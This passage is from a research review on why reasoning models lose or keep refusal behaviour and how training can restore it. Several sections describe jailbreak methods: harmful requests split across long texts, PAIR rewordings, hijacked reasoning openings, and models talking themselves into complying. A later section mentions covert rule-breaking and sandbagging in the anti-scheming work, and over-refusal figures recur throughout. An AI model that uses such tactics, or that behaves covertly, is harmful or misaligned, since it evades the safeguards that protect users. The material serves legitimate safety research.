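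Neither explanation covers every case. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the pattern of losing safety while keeping reasoning ability did not appear in two runs with Qwen2.5 14B, or in Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. Forgetting probably explains part of the general rise in compliance, but not why the style of the reasoning examples matters so much or why a single excuse changes a model's internal scores within one trace.

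### Keeping refusal with fifty examples

Yong and Bach next added safety examples from STAR-1 to s1.1-7B's training data. In these examples, a model identifies the kind of request, recalls the relevant rule and explains why it should refuse. Adding 50 of them to the 1,000 reasoning examples reduced harmful compliance from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model did as well as before in mathematics and science. On WildJailbreak, harmful compliance fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. The same method worked almost as well with a Llama model.

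The researchers prevented the loss of refusal by starting again from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which still refused, and training it on both kinds of example together. The result shows how little data it takes to keep refusal during reasoning training, but not how much refusal remained in the original s1.1-7B.

Some repairs to finished models use little data. Yin and colleagues used 700 examples, and Latif and colleagues used 30 training prompts to reduce unsafe output from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, though the same language model judged both the training and the final test. So few examples can't teach a model much about the many kinds of harmful request. More likely, the models still had that knowledge and needed to learn to act on it in their reasoning traces. Such repairs can also have drawbacks, including over-refusal.

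About 37% of the safe replies from the model trained with 50 safety examples followed traces that still contained self-jailbreaking. The model generated an innocent purpose for the request and refused anyway, so an excuse alone is not enough to produce a harmful answer. Its compliance score had also fallen, so excuses probably matter most in a model that already leans towards complying.

### Harm that the model has to infer

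In these experiments, the request itself was harmful, so the model could recognise the harm before it began to reason. Sometimes the harm becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of a long text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also refuse in such cases.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests and prepared each in four forms. One form stated the whole request in a single passage. The other three split it into pieces, none of which stated the full aim. The model had to join two complementary pieces, follow a chain of three, or combine four after working out an unstated connection. The final instruction was always the same harmless-sounding request to put the information together. The researchers presented the pieces alone or scattered them through books, making the full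 text 16,000 or 64,000 tokens long.

The table gives the average percentage of safe responses from 15 models.

| Form of the request | Pieces alone | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Two pieces | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Chain of three | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Four pieces with an unstated connection | 52 | 40 | 40 |

A long text made little difference to the share of safe responses when it stated the request in full. Splitting the request reduced that share by at least 40 percentage points, even without any surrounding text. The real gap may be wider, because a response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest score for harmful compliance, so partial help counted as safe.

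When a request was split into four pieces within the longest text, GPT-5.2 responded safely 78% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 42% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%. All three models have since had successors. The problem isn't limited to reasoning models, because GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, fell from 100% safe responses on directly stated requests to an average of 24% on split ones, even without surrounding text.

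Refusal that depends on the wording of a request would miss these cases for two reasons. First, refusal training mostly pairs a stated request with a refusal, so a model can learn to react to words and phrases that mark a request as harmful. Here, the final instruction contains no such wording, and no passage expresses the whole aim. Second, refusal training mostly acts before the reply begins, when the harm in a stated request is already clear. If the model has to infer the request, the full aim may first appear in its own trace or answer, after it has started to help.

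In just over half of the split requests, at least one piece still contained some sign of harm, which may have prompted some of the refusals. The task also differs slightly between conditions, because a stated request requires the model to supply something the text doesn't provide, while a split request requires it to combine material already there. Models may summarise harmful material more readily than they produce it, which could explain part of the gap.

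Failure to understand the text can't explain it, because GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed 95% to 100% of the harmless aims that Fu and colleagues split in the same way. But reconstructing an aim is different from recognising that it is harmful. The researchers examined the model's reasoning traces on split requests in 16,000-token texts, at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Complied without recognising the harm | Recognised the harm, warned and complied |
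|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, most failures differed from self-jailbreaking because the model never identified the harm. With more reasoning, it had a chance to do so. The larger GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 12% safe responses at low effort to 63% at high effort in the longest texts. GPT-OSS models learned to reason about safety rules, so longer reasoning traces may not help models without such training.

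Safety training for reasoning models carried over only partly to split requests. R1-7B responded safely to 72% of stated requests and 34% of split ones. After training on STAR-1, the source of Yong and Bach's 50 examples, it responded safely to every stated request but only 55% of split ones. A standing instruction to consider the harmful implications of combined information raised the average safe share on split requests from 20% to 76% in GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% in GPT-5.2. Both models could evidently recognise much of the harm they had missed once explicitly told to look for it.

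## Whether the decision to refuse is made before or during reasoning

An excuse for complying in a reasoning trace can affect whether the model refuses only if the model hasn't already decided when it writes the excuse. If the model's internal state settles the decision before the trace begins, refusal training on direct answers has a good chance of transferring, because the model decides at the same point as it does in chat. Reasoning would then add little safety, because it would rarely change the answer. If the decision depends on the trace, the model has to refuse even after writing pages of text unlike anything in its refusal examples, but reasoning could also prevent harmful answers that the model would have given directly.

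### Predicting the answer from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that whether a model refuses is largely settled early. They tested four open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, on 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless ones that tend to trigger refusals. They chose difficult prompts because no model complied more than 12% of the time on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, which leaves little variation to explain. On the difficult requests, harmful compliance ranged from 26.5% in GPT-OSS-20B to 86.9% in Qwen3-8B.

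Each model answered every prompt once, and the final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers agreed that it was one. The researchers then trained a probe to predict this verdict from the last-layer activations at the first token of the trace, and tested it on held-out prompts. For this experiment they enlarged the harmless set to 6,750 prompts.

They measured the probes' success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refused prompt than to a randomly chosen answered one. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76% to 88%. A second probe, which was given only the first token the model wrote, did little better than guessing, so the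 other probes' accuracy comes from information in the activations beyond the opening word.

The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end. Some rise is inevitable, because a model can't react to the harmful part of a request before reading it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) also places the turn towards refusal late, based on a small medical test that put the model's internal state into words. While the model was reading, concern about safety appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. Refusal language appeared during reading for only 5 of the 14, but for all 14 once the model began to generate. In six other cases, the same concern appeared and the model complied anyway.

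To see how the signal develops, Ri and colleagues also measured how well refused and answered prompts separate at each position t in the trace:

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² ÷ V(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations for runs that end in refusal and in compliance, and V is the variance within the two groups. J was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace and rose again at the end. Five other models, including R1-8B, had the same pattern. Traces about different subjects have different activations, and this extra variation can lower J even if the difference between the averages remains. The fall in the middle therefore doesn't have to mean that the model stops representing a decision.

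The high value at R1-8B's first token is also compatible with the onset refusal collapse that Yang and colleagues measured there, because the refusal signal could drop for every request and still be higher for those the model later refuses.

A successful prediction doesn't prove that the early activations cause the outcome. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested for causation in a different choice, whether a reasoning model calls a tool. They could often predict the choice before the trace began. When they steered the activations along the direction their probe found, the choice changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often contained a justification for the new choice. Early activations can therefore influence what a model later does, but the wide range suggests that much can still depend on what follows.

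### How much the rest of the trace changes

Ri and colleagues next tested how firmly the start of a trace fixes the answer. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, the continuation variance is

4q(1 − q)

averaged over the traces. If half the answers are refusals, q is 0.5 and the variance is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. If 95% are refusals, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. With only eight answers per cut, outcomes as random as a coin toss would average 0.875.

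After a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the trace grew. The researchers conclude that reasoning about safety resembles completing a text more than deliberating. But an average of 0.2 could also arise if the answers were unanimous at about three-quarters of the cuts and evenly split at the rest. The measure also doesn't compare one cut with the next. If all the answers were harmful at the 20% mark and all were refusals at the end, the variance would be zero both times, even though the later reasoning had reversed the outcome.

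Researchers tested for such reversals directly by examining traces sentence by sentence. They took 500 prompts, sampled four traces for each, and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched between refusal and compliance at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the switch and 100 from the trace as it stood after.

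Most switches in the reasoning between favoring refusal and favoring compliance (71% to 92%) had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so reasoning can alter the outcome but rarely does so by switching sides. This test doesn't measure the influence of reasoning that favors one side throughout, because it only examines switches.

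To test the effect of reasoning as a whole, Ri and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without it, then compared the majority verdicts. Between 70% and 97% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model and prompt set. No model clearly improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, while the other three models tended to comply with more of both. The result for Qwen3-8B agrees with the higher compliance with harmful requests that Latif and colleagues and Yan and colleagues measured in that model. Forcing the models to reason past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

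These results are better evidence that reasoning doesn't improve the models' judgement than that it has no effect, since up to 30% of verdicts changed when the models answered without a trace, a substantial share. Some of those changes may have occurred because developers trained the models to reason every time, which may make answering without a trace unfamiliar. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only open models of moderate size.

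### One prompt, several traces

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the prompt alone determines the outcome. If it does, different reasoning traces for the same prompt should lead to the same result. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then added 500 borderline ones for this analysis because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the originals. For each prompt, a model wrote up to five traces and then five answers from each completed trace.

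A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the trace. Refusals scored 0, and other answers received the average of their ratings for how specific and how convincing they were. The researchers then calculated the standard deviation across all 25 answers to a prompt and across the five answers from a single trace. For example, if a prompt had two traces, and every answer from one scored 0 while every answer from the other scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across the prompt but 0 within each trace, so the choice of trace would account for all the variation.

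| Model | Average score | Standard deviation across a prompt | Standard deviation within a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed roughly halved the variation in scores in the two distilled DeepSeek models and removed nearly all of it in GPT-OSS-20B. Some reduction would occur even if the trace had no effect on the answer, because small groups of answers vary less on average than the larger group that contains them. For example, if one answer out of 25 scored 1 and the others scored 0, the standard deviation would be 0.196 across the prompt and 0.08 on average within the traces. This effect could explain a good part of the reduction in some models, but it could hardly explain a reduction as large as GPT-OSS-20B's.

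Results for individual prompts avoid this problem. For one prompt, the answers from R1-8B's five traces averaged 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the ten answers sampled from any one trace all received the same score. For another prompt, the answers from GPT-OSS-20B's five traces averaged 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0. For these prompts, either result was possible before the model wrote a trace, and the trace then determined the result.

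The researchers selected prompts like these, with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across the prompt and at most 0.03 within the traces, and drew 32 at random for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, each time having the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times. In R1-8B, the variation fell steeply near the start of the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole trace.

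The two opening sentences that gave R1-8B average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 were both used with one of these selected prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested five openings with similar meanings on that prompt, first in R1-8B and then in R1-7B. The table gives the average scores.

| Opening sentence | R1-8B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.87 | 1.00 |
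| E | 0.18 | 0.58 |

R1-7B's scores for openings B and C were nearly as far apart. For each of the six prompts the researchers list, R1-8B averaged 0.00 after one opening and at least 0.77 after another. Some openings, such as E, left the outcome uncertain. The models may behave alike because both were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but the researchers did not test openings from R1-7B in R1-8B or try any of them in DeepSeek-R1.

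Researchers suggest that imitating traces may teach a model to write out deliberation without fully using it to decide. GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained partly through rewards, spreads the decision over more of its trace than R1-8B does. But it is also more than twice the size of R1-8B, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

### How both findings can hold

The two studies measure different parts of the same variation. If a model writes several traces for each of many prompts, and several answers from each trace, the total variance of the outcomes is the sum of three parts:

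total = between prompts + between traces for the same prompt + between answers from the same trace

A probe at the first token can capture only the variation between prompts. Activations there depend on the prompt and the token itself, so two traces for the same prompt that both begin with "Okay" have the same activations at that token, however they end. Continuation variance measures how much answers still vary once the trace, or the start of it, is fixed. The low values that Ri and colleagues found for complete traces therefore agree with the small standard deviations within a trace that Yamaguchi and colleagues found. Yamaguchi and colleagues set out to detect the remaining variation, which is between traces for the same prompt.

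Whether a model refuses can be highly predictable across many prompts even if the reasoning trace determines the outcome for a large minority of them. Suppose a model always refuses 30 of 100 prompts and always answers another 30. For the other 40, the outcome depends on the trace, and half end in refusal. A probe that perfectly estimated each prompt's chance of refusal would have an AUROC of 0.92 and a balanced accuracy of 80%. Both figures are within the ranges that Ri and colleagues measured. But an imperfect probe could produce the same figures for a model whose outcomes were all fixed before reasoning, so the figures don't show whether traces determine any outcomes.

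The choice of prompts also matters. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues followed the decision sentence by sentence only on prompts where they already knew that the reasoning trace changed the outcome. They required a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across the prompt. Based on the average standard deviations, at most about a tenth of the prompts could have met that requirement for GPT-OSS-20B, a quarter for Qwen3-8B and half for R1-8B, and the true shares are probably lower. For GPT-OSS-20B at least, the prompt alone usually determined the outcome.

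The studies also define "early" differently. A cut after a fifth of a trace usually comes well after the opening sentence. Answers sampled from that point will agree with one another whether the prompt or the opening sentence fixed the outcome. For R1-8B, the evidence on uncertain prompts suggests that the decision is made in the first sentence of the trace rather than before the trace begins.

Whether a model decides to refuse before its reasoning trace or in the trace's opening sentence matters for transfer, even though the two points are only a few words apart. If the model decides before the trace, it can draw directly on what it learned from refusals in chat. A decision in the opening sentence depends on how the model learned to begin a trace, and a distilled model learns this largely from the larger model's examples.

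The early state and the reasoning trace can also both affect whether the model refuses. The state at the end of a request may make one kind of opening to the trace more likely than another, and would then affect the answer mostly through that opening. This would fit the steering results in *Beyond a Single Direction*.

### Developers' figures with and without reasoning

Several Claude models can answer in a default mode or with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before answering. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published results for four models in both modes on a standard test and a harder one. The standard test used about 6,000 handwritten prompts. The harder test used 70,000 harmful requests, many less explicit about their purpose, and 70,000 harmless ones, many with elaborate justifications or an academic framing. Each cell of the table gives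 two percentages, the first for the default mode and the second for extended thinking. Harmful compliance means any reply to a harmful request that Anthropic did not grade harmless.

| Model | Harmful compliance, standard | Over-refusal, standard | Harmful compliance, harder | Over-refusal, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.80 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.58 | 0.95 / 0.71 |
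| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63 / 1.47 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 1.56 / 1.65 | 11.69 / 5.32 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.55 / 1.05 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 1.81 | 7.15 / 4.87 |

These figures only partly fit Ri and colleagues' findings. On the harder test, extended thinking reduced Haiku 4.5's over-refusal but nearly doubled its harmful compliance, which is the trade-off they describe. But with extended thinking, Opus 4.6 made fewer errors of both kinds on both tests, by more than Anthropic's margins of error. On the harder test, Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors of both kinds, and Sonnet 4.5 refused less than half as many harmless requests with almost no change in harmful compliance. Reasoning can therefore improve at least some models' judgement about what to refuse.

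If a model gives harmless replies to over 99% of harmful requests both with and without extended thinking, the two modes must agree on nearly all of them, whether the decision is made before or during reasoning. The small absolute differences between modes are therefore little evidence that the outcome is usually settled before reasoning begins. Overall rates also hide changes in opposite directions. If extended thinking turned ten refusals into harmful answers and ten harmful answers into refusals, the rate would stay the same. Only results for each prompt, like those of Ri and colleagues, can reveal such changes.

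Results for other Claude models are similar. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that extended thinking raised the share of harmless replies to harmful requests from 98.45% to 99.06% for Opus 4.1 and from 96.88% to 97.67% for Opus 4, though the margins of error overlap. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic measured over-refusal on the harder test at 0.17% in the default mode and 0.18% with extended thinking, and described the model's handling of the harder harmful requests as consistent across the two modes.

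Newer system cards no longer allow this comparison. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, without added instructions and reported 96.34% harmless replies and 0.09% over-refusal, with and without thinking combined. On Anthropic's consumer site, where Opus 5 always reasons, the figures were 98.54% and 0.47%, but the site's safety instructions could also explain the difference. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, always reasons, so it can't be tested without thinking.

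## Training refusal into the reasoning itself

If refusals learned from direct answers don't reliably carry over to the reasoning trace, a simple remedy would be to ask the model to think about safety before it replies. In *SaRO*, Mou, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried this on two chat models with conventional refusal training. They instructed each model to restate the request, check it against safety policies and then review its own reasoning. The table shows how the rates, in percent, changed when they added this instruction. The PAIR requests are harmful ones that another language model reworded to get past refusals.

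| Model | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, PAIR | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.95 → 4.50 | 6.04 → 5.12 | 15.87 → 22.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.65 → 36.50 | 47.65 → 61.45 | 7.17 → 6.00 |

Llama's harmful compliance hardly changed, but it refused more harmless requests. Qwen's harmful compliance rose by almost 14 points on the PAIR requests and barely changed on WildJailbreak. Asking for safety reasoning was not enough to make either model safer. It can also make a model more vulnerable, although the evidence comes from one model and one kind of attack.

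Mou and colleagues then trained base models to write such reasoning, using about 10,500 examples, of which 2,505 concerned safety. They trained one version of each model only on requests and answers, and another also on traces that GPT-4o had written under the same instruction. They then gave the second version preference training that favoured traces in which the model considered safety earlier. MMLU tests general knowledge, and higher scores are better.

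| Model and training | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, PAIR | Over-refusal, XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, answers only | 39.82 | 76.84 | 14.57 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, traces and answers | 23.35 | 35.23 | 7.83 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, with preference training | 13.75 | 27.81 | 7.39 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, answers only | 32.20 | 58.77 | 9.57 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, traces and answers | 27.20 | 43.88 | 3.70 | 68.6 |
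| Qwen2-7B, with preference training | 13.30 | 23.20 | 5.22 | 68.4 |

Adding reasoning traces to the same examples reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. But Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has conventional refusal training on a far larger scale, complied with only 3.95% and 6.04% of the same two sets of harmful requests. None of the Llama versions that Mou and colleagues trained came close to those rates, though the best of them refused half as many harmless requests as Meta's model. A model seems to learn more from each reasoning example than from each direct answer, but training on many direct answers can still produce a model that is harder to misuse. The traces also slowed replies, lengthening Llama's average answer to ordinary questions from 154 to 431 tokens. Training on the shortest of five sampled traces cut this to 255 tokens but slightly increased harmful compliance.

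Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of safety examples. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B in four ways and tested each version on harmful requests in plain form and in disguises such as persuasion, ciphers and other languages. The table gives average harmful compliance, in percent.

| Form of the training examples | Without safety examples | With safety examples |
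|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 39.7 | 26.0 |
| Traces and answers | 28.5 | 7.6 |

All four versions scored between 43.8% and 45.3% on tests of general ability. Here reasoning examples lowered harmful compliance even without safety data, whereas Yong and Bach found that training on harmless reasoning examples raised it. Their models already refused harmful requests before that training, while Llama-2-7B almost never did.

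A safety trace probably helps because the model reads it before it writes the answer. Mou and colleagues gave base models 200 harmful requests, each followed by a safety trace from their trained Llama model. The traces cut the rate of harmful answers from 100% to between 1% and 6% on one test set and between 8% and 20% on WildJailbreak. The starting rate is suspiciously high, because the same Llama base model complied with only 61% of requests from the first set in the main tests, but the fall is too large to dismiss. Qi and colleagues also found that base models gave fewer harmful answers when supplied with the opening words of a refusal.

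### Repairing a reasoning model with short refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared short refusals with safety reasoning as training data to make a finished reasoning model safer. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, which other developers had made from a 32-billion-weight Qwen chat model, on 1,000 harmful requests. One version paired every request with a short refusal. The other used examples from SafeChain, a collection of long traces that discuss the request before declining it. The accuracy figures are averages across three tests of mathematics and science.

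| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| s1.1-32B after short refusals | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain traces | 30.8 | 56.3 |

Training on short refusals restored safety far better than training on SafeChain traces, but it lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points (about 49% in relative terms), compared with 7.1 points (about 11%) for SafeChain. After training on short refusals, the model reasoned worse than the chat model it came from.

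Two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models followed a similar pattern. Training on short refusals lowered each model's science test score by about 15 points. Training on the SafeChain traces lowered the score of one, a distilled DeepSeek model, by only 1 point, but its harmful compliance fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points after training on the same traces and became no safer.

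Each short refusal in the training data came after a reasoning trace consisting of one fixed sentence, "I should not answer this question!" Huang and colleagues therefore trained the model to refuse in the same format in which they tested it. Their experiment doesn't show whether refusals without a trace would have transferred to reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the idea that direct refusals fail to transfer.

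One fixed sentence was enough for the model to refuse, which does count against the stronger claim that a reasoning model has to learn to reason about safety before it can refuse. This agrees with the evidence from Ri and colleagues that reasoning about safety is mostly not deliberation, and with the finding that the opening of a reasoning trace can determine the answer.

The comparison also favoured the short refusals because their requests came from BeaverTails, the same collection as the test questions, while the SafeChain requests came from elsewhere. Neither training set contained harmless requests, so the model had no examples showing when a one-sentence trace was inappropriate. It may have learned to reason less about everything, which would explain why its score on one mathematics test fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. Huang and colleagues did not measure an over-refusal rate, which could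 have tested this. They used only supervised training and caution that reinforcement learning might give different results.

A loss this large can be avoided. When Yong and Bach mixed 50 safety traces into a model's reasoning training, the model kept its ability in mathematics and science.

### Deliberative alignment

Many collections of safety traces follow a procedure that OpenAI published in December 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts from the observation that ordinary refusal training shows a model many labelled examples and leaves it to infer the rules behind them. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to apply them in its trace. It has four steps:

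1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each request in a safety dataset, it adds the relevant policy to the model's instructions. The model writes a trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that can also read the policy filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the examples and fine-tunes the model on what remains.
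4. In reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scores the model's new replies.

The central idea is the difference between the input in step 2 and the input in step 3. If x is the request, c the trace and y the answer, the examples come from

(c, y) ~ P(c, y | policy, x)

but the training loss is

L = −log P(c, y | x)

To assign the trace a high probability without seeing the policy, the model has to learn the policy's content and when it applies. For the payroll request, a trained model might recall a rule against impersonation, note that the email would break it, and decline.

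Because step 1 leaves out safety data, a model trained this way learns to refuse in the format it will use, and doesn't depend on refusals carrying over from direct answers.

OpenAI reported that o1, a reasoning model it trained with this method, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. In one example, o1 decoded a request written in a cipher, recognised that the user wanted help hiding from the police, and refused. Conventional refusal training often failed on such unfamiliar input. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the method contributed. o1-preview, an early model in the series, complied with most of the harmful requests that Andriushchenko and Flammarion rephrased in the past tense.

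In a critique of the method, Halstead and Westover point out that the reward model in step 4 isn't given the trace. The reward therefore can't directly favour traces that merely sound safe. But they argue that withholding the trace creates another problem, because the reward model can't always detect when an answer misdescribes how the trained model reached it. A model that sometimes misdescribes its reasoning could then earn more reward than one that never does.

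OpenAI has since used a similar sequence of examples and rewards to train its open GPT-OSS models to reason about safety rules. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* extends the method beyond refusal to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that improvement may come from the models' awareness that they might be under evaluation, which often appeared in their traces and itself reduced covert actions.

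Others have used the method to pass safety reasoning from large models to small ones, with mixed success. Pathmanathan and Huang found that a larger and safer teacher model did not reliably produce a safer student. They also found that Qwen2.5-14B lost 48% to 57% of its performance on general tests after training on traces from a weak 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students' refusals were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful request. For many requests that had drawn an unsafe reply on a single try, most of the eight replies were safe. Even after reinforcement learning, choosing the reply least similar to the original chat model's behaviour reduced harmful compliance by a further 22% to 48%, depending on the test.

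### Ideal traces and flawed ones

*STAR-1* (2025) describes a small public version of deliberative alignment's supervised stage. Its developers sorted about 41,000 requests into eight categories of harm, attached a policy to each, had DeepSeek-R1 write the traces, and then selected 1,000 examples. SafeChain uses no policies. A reasoning model writes several replies to each request, and a safety classifier keeps the safe ones. A third method, SafePath, concentrates on the start of the trace. In all three, the model imitates traces that go well throughout.

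In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained only on such traces never learns what to do after a mistake. They selected traces from R1-7B and from a version of it trained on STAR-1 in which the first steps were safe and the final answer was harmful. Harmfulness rose steadily as these traces went on. Selecting traces this way guaranteed some rise, so the analysis shows how such failures unfold but not how common they are.

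To fix this, the researchers put mistakes into the training examples. In 800 of them, the trace begins with a justification for a harmful request, followed by recognition of the error and a refusal. Another 200 begin with a refusal of a harmless request, followed by recognition that the worry is unfounded and a helpful answer. The table gives percentages for R1-7B. To make the hijacked traces, the researchers had another model insert a turn towards compliance into a safe trace, and R1-7B had to continue from there.

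| Training | Harmful compliance, StrongReject | Harmful compliance, hijacked traces | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 74.7 | 16.8 |
| STAR-1 | 6.0 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| SafeChain | 38.0 | 44.0 | 28.8 |
| Corrected mistakes | 2.0 | 9.3 | 18.0 |

The model trained on corrected mistakes scored 93.4% on a mathematics test, up from 92.8%, and 36.5% on a coding test, down from 37.6%. Training R1-7B on STAR-1 taught it to refuse plain harmful requests but not to recover once its reasoning had gone wrong, and more than doubled over-refusal. The hijacked traces closely resemble the 800 training examples, so the results on those traces overstate how well the new method works. The over-refusal results don't have this problem, but the new method's 200 harmless training examples probably explain much of the difference, since the STAR-1 set used here had none.

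Peng, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea using reinforcement learning in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (October 2025, revised 2026). They first showed that models readily follow a reasoning trace they are given. When R1-7B had to continue from the first 200 words of a trace by the safest model in its family, its share of safe answers rose from 36% to 64%. The safest model's share fell from 72% to 35% when it had to continue from a trace by the least safe one.

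Their method, RECAP, trains the model to overcome this weakness. For half of the safety-related training requests, the researchers begin the trace with flawed reasoning from another model. A harmful request gets an opening that plans to comply, and a harmless one gets an opening that plans to refuse. The model continues the trace and earns a reward only if its final answer is appropriate. Training changes the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, not those of the supplied opening, so the model learns to abandon the flawed plan without learning to produce one.

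The table gives results for R1-8B, in percent. The last three rows use the same requests, including 3,000 mathematics problems. Higher is better in the last two columns.

| Training | Harmful compliance, StrongReject | Harmful compliance, StrongReject with a flawed opening | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Helpfulness, XSTest | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 55.0 | 75.6 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
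| STAR-1 | 23.0 | 40.6 | 24.5 | 78.4 | 81.8 |
| SafeChain | 32.0 | 39.6 | 53.4 | 90.4 | 79.4 |
| Supervised examples | 26.5 | 42.5 | 28.4 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| Rewards, no flawed openings | 3.2 | 20.8 | 27.1 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| Rewards with flawed openings | 0.3 | 1.3 | 11.3 | 91.9 | 83.6 |

Rewarding only the final answer nearly eliminated harmful compliance on plain requests, even though the model had no safe traces to imitate. A model can evidently learn to refuse after reasoning if its training includes reasoning and scores the answer that follows. These rewards also increased over-refusal, but training with flawed openings removed the increase. That training also helped on WildJailbreak, where the test supplied no opening, so the model had learned more than how to handle flawed openings. In R1-14B, training with flawed openings reduced harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 22.4% to 8.4%,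 but there was no increase in over-refusal to remove.

When Peng and colleagues replaced the flawed openings with safe ones from STAR-1, the model ended up less safe than with no openings. It could earn the reward by continuing a good plan without having to form one. Using flawed openings for every harmful request also worked less well than using them for half, because the model got no practice starting safely by itself.

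### Matching the reasoning to the risk

A model may recognise the harm in a plain request after one sentence of reasoning but need more to find it inside a role-play or a coding task. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the tokens in Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning traces dealt with safety. For the simplest harmful requests, the share was 55% when the model refused and 27% when it complied. For the most complex, it was 25% when the model refused and 6% when it complied. Harmful compliance rose from 9% for the simplest requests to 58% for the most complex. This doesn't establish that too little safety reasoning caused the failures, because a trace heading for a refusal will naturally include more of the reasons for it.

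The researchers support the causal reading with a theorem. They represent a disguised request as the average of one harmful concept, c₀, and k harmless ones:

x = (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k) / (k + 1)

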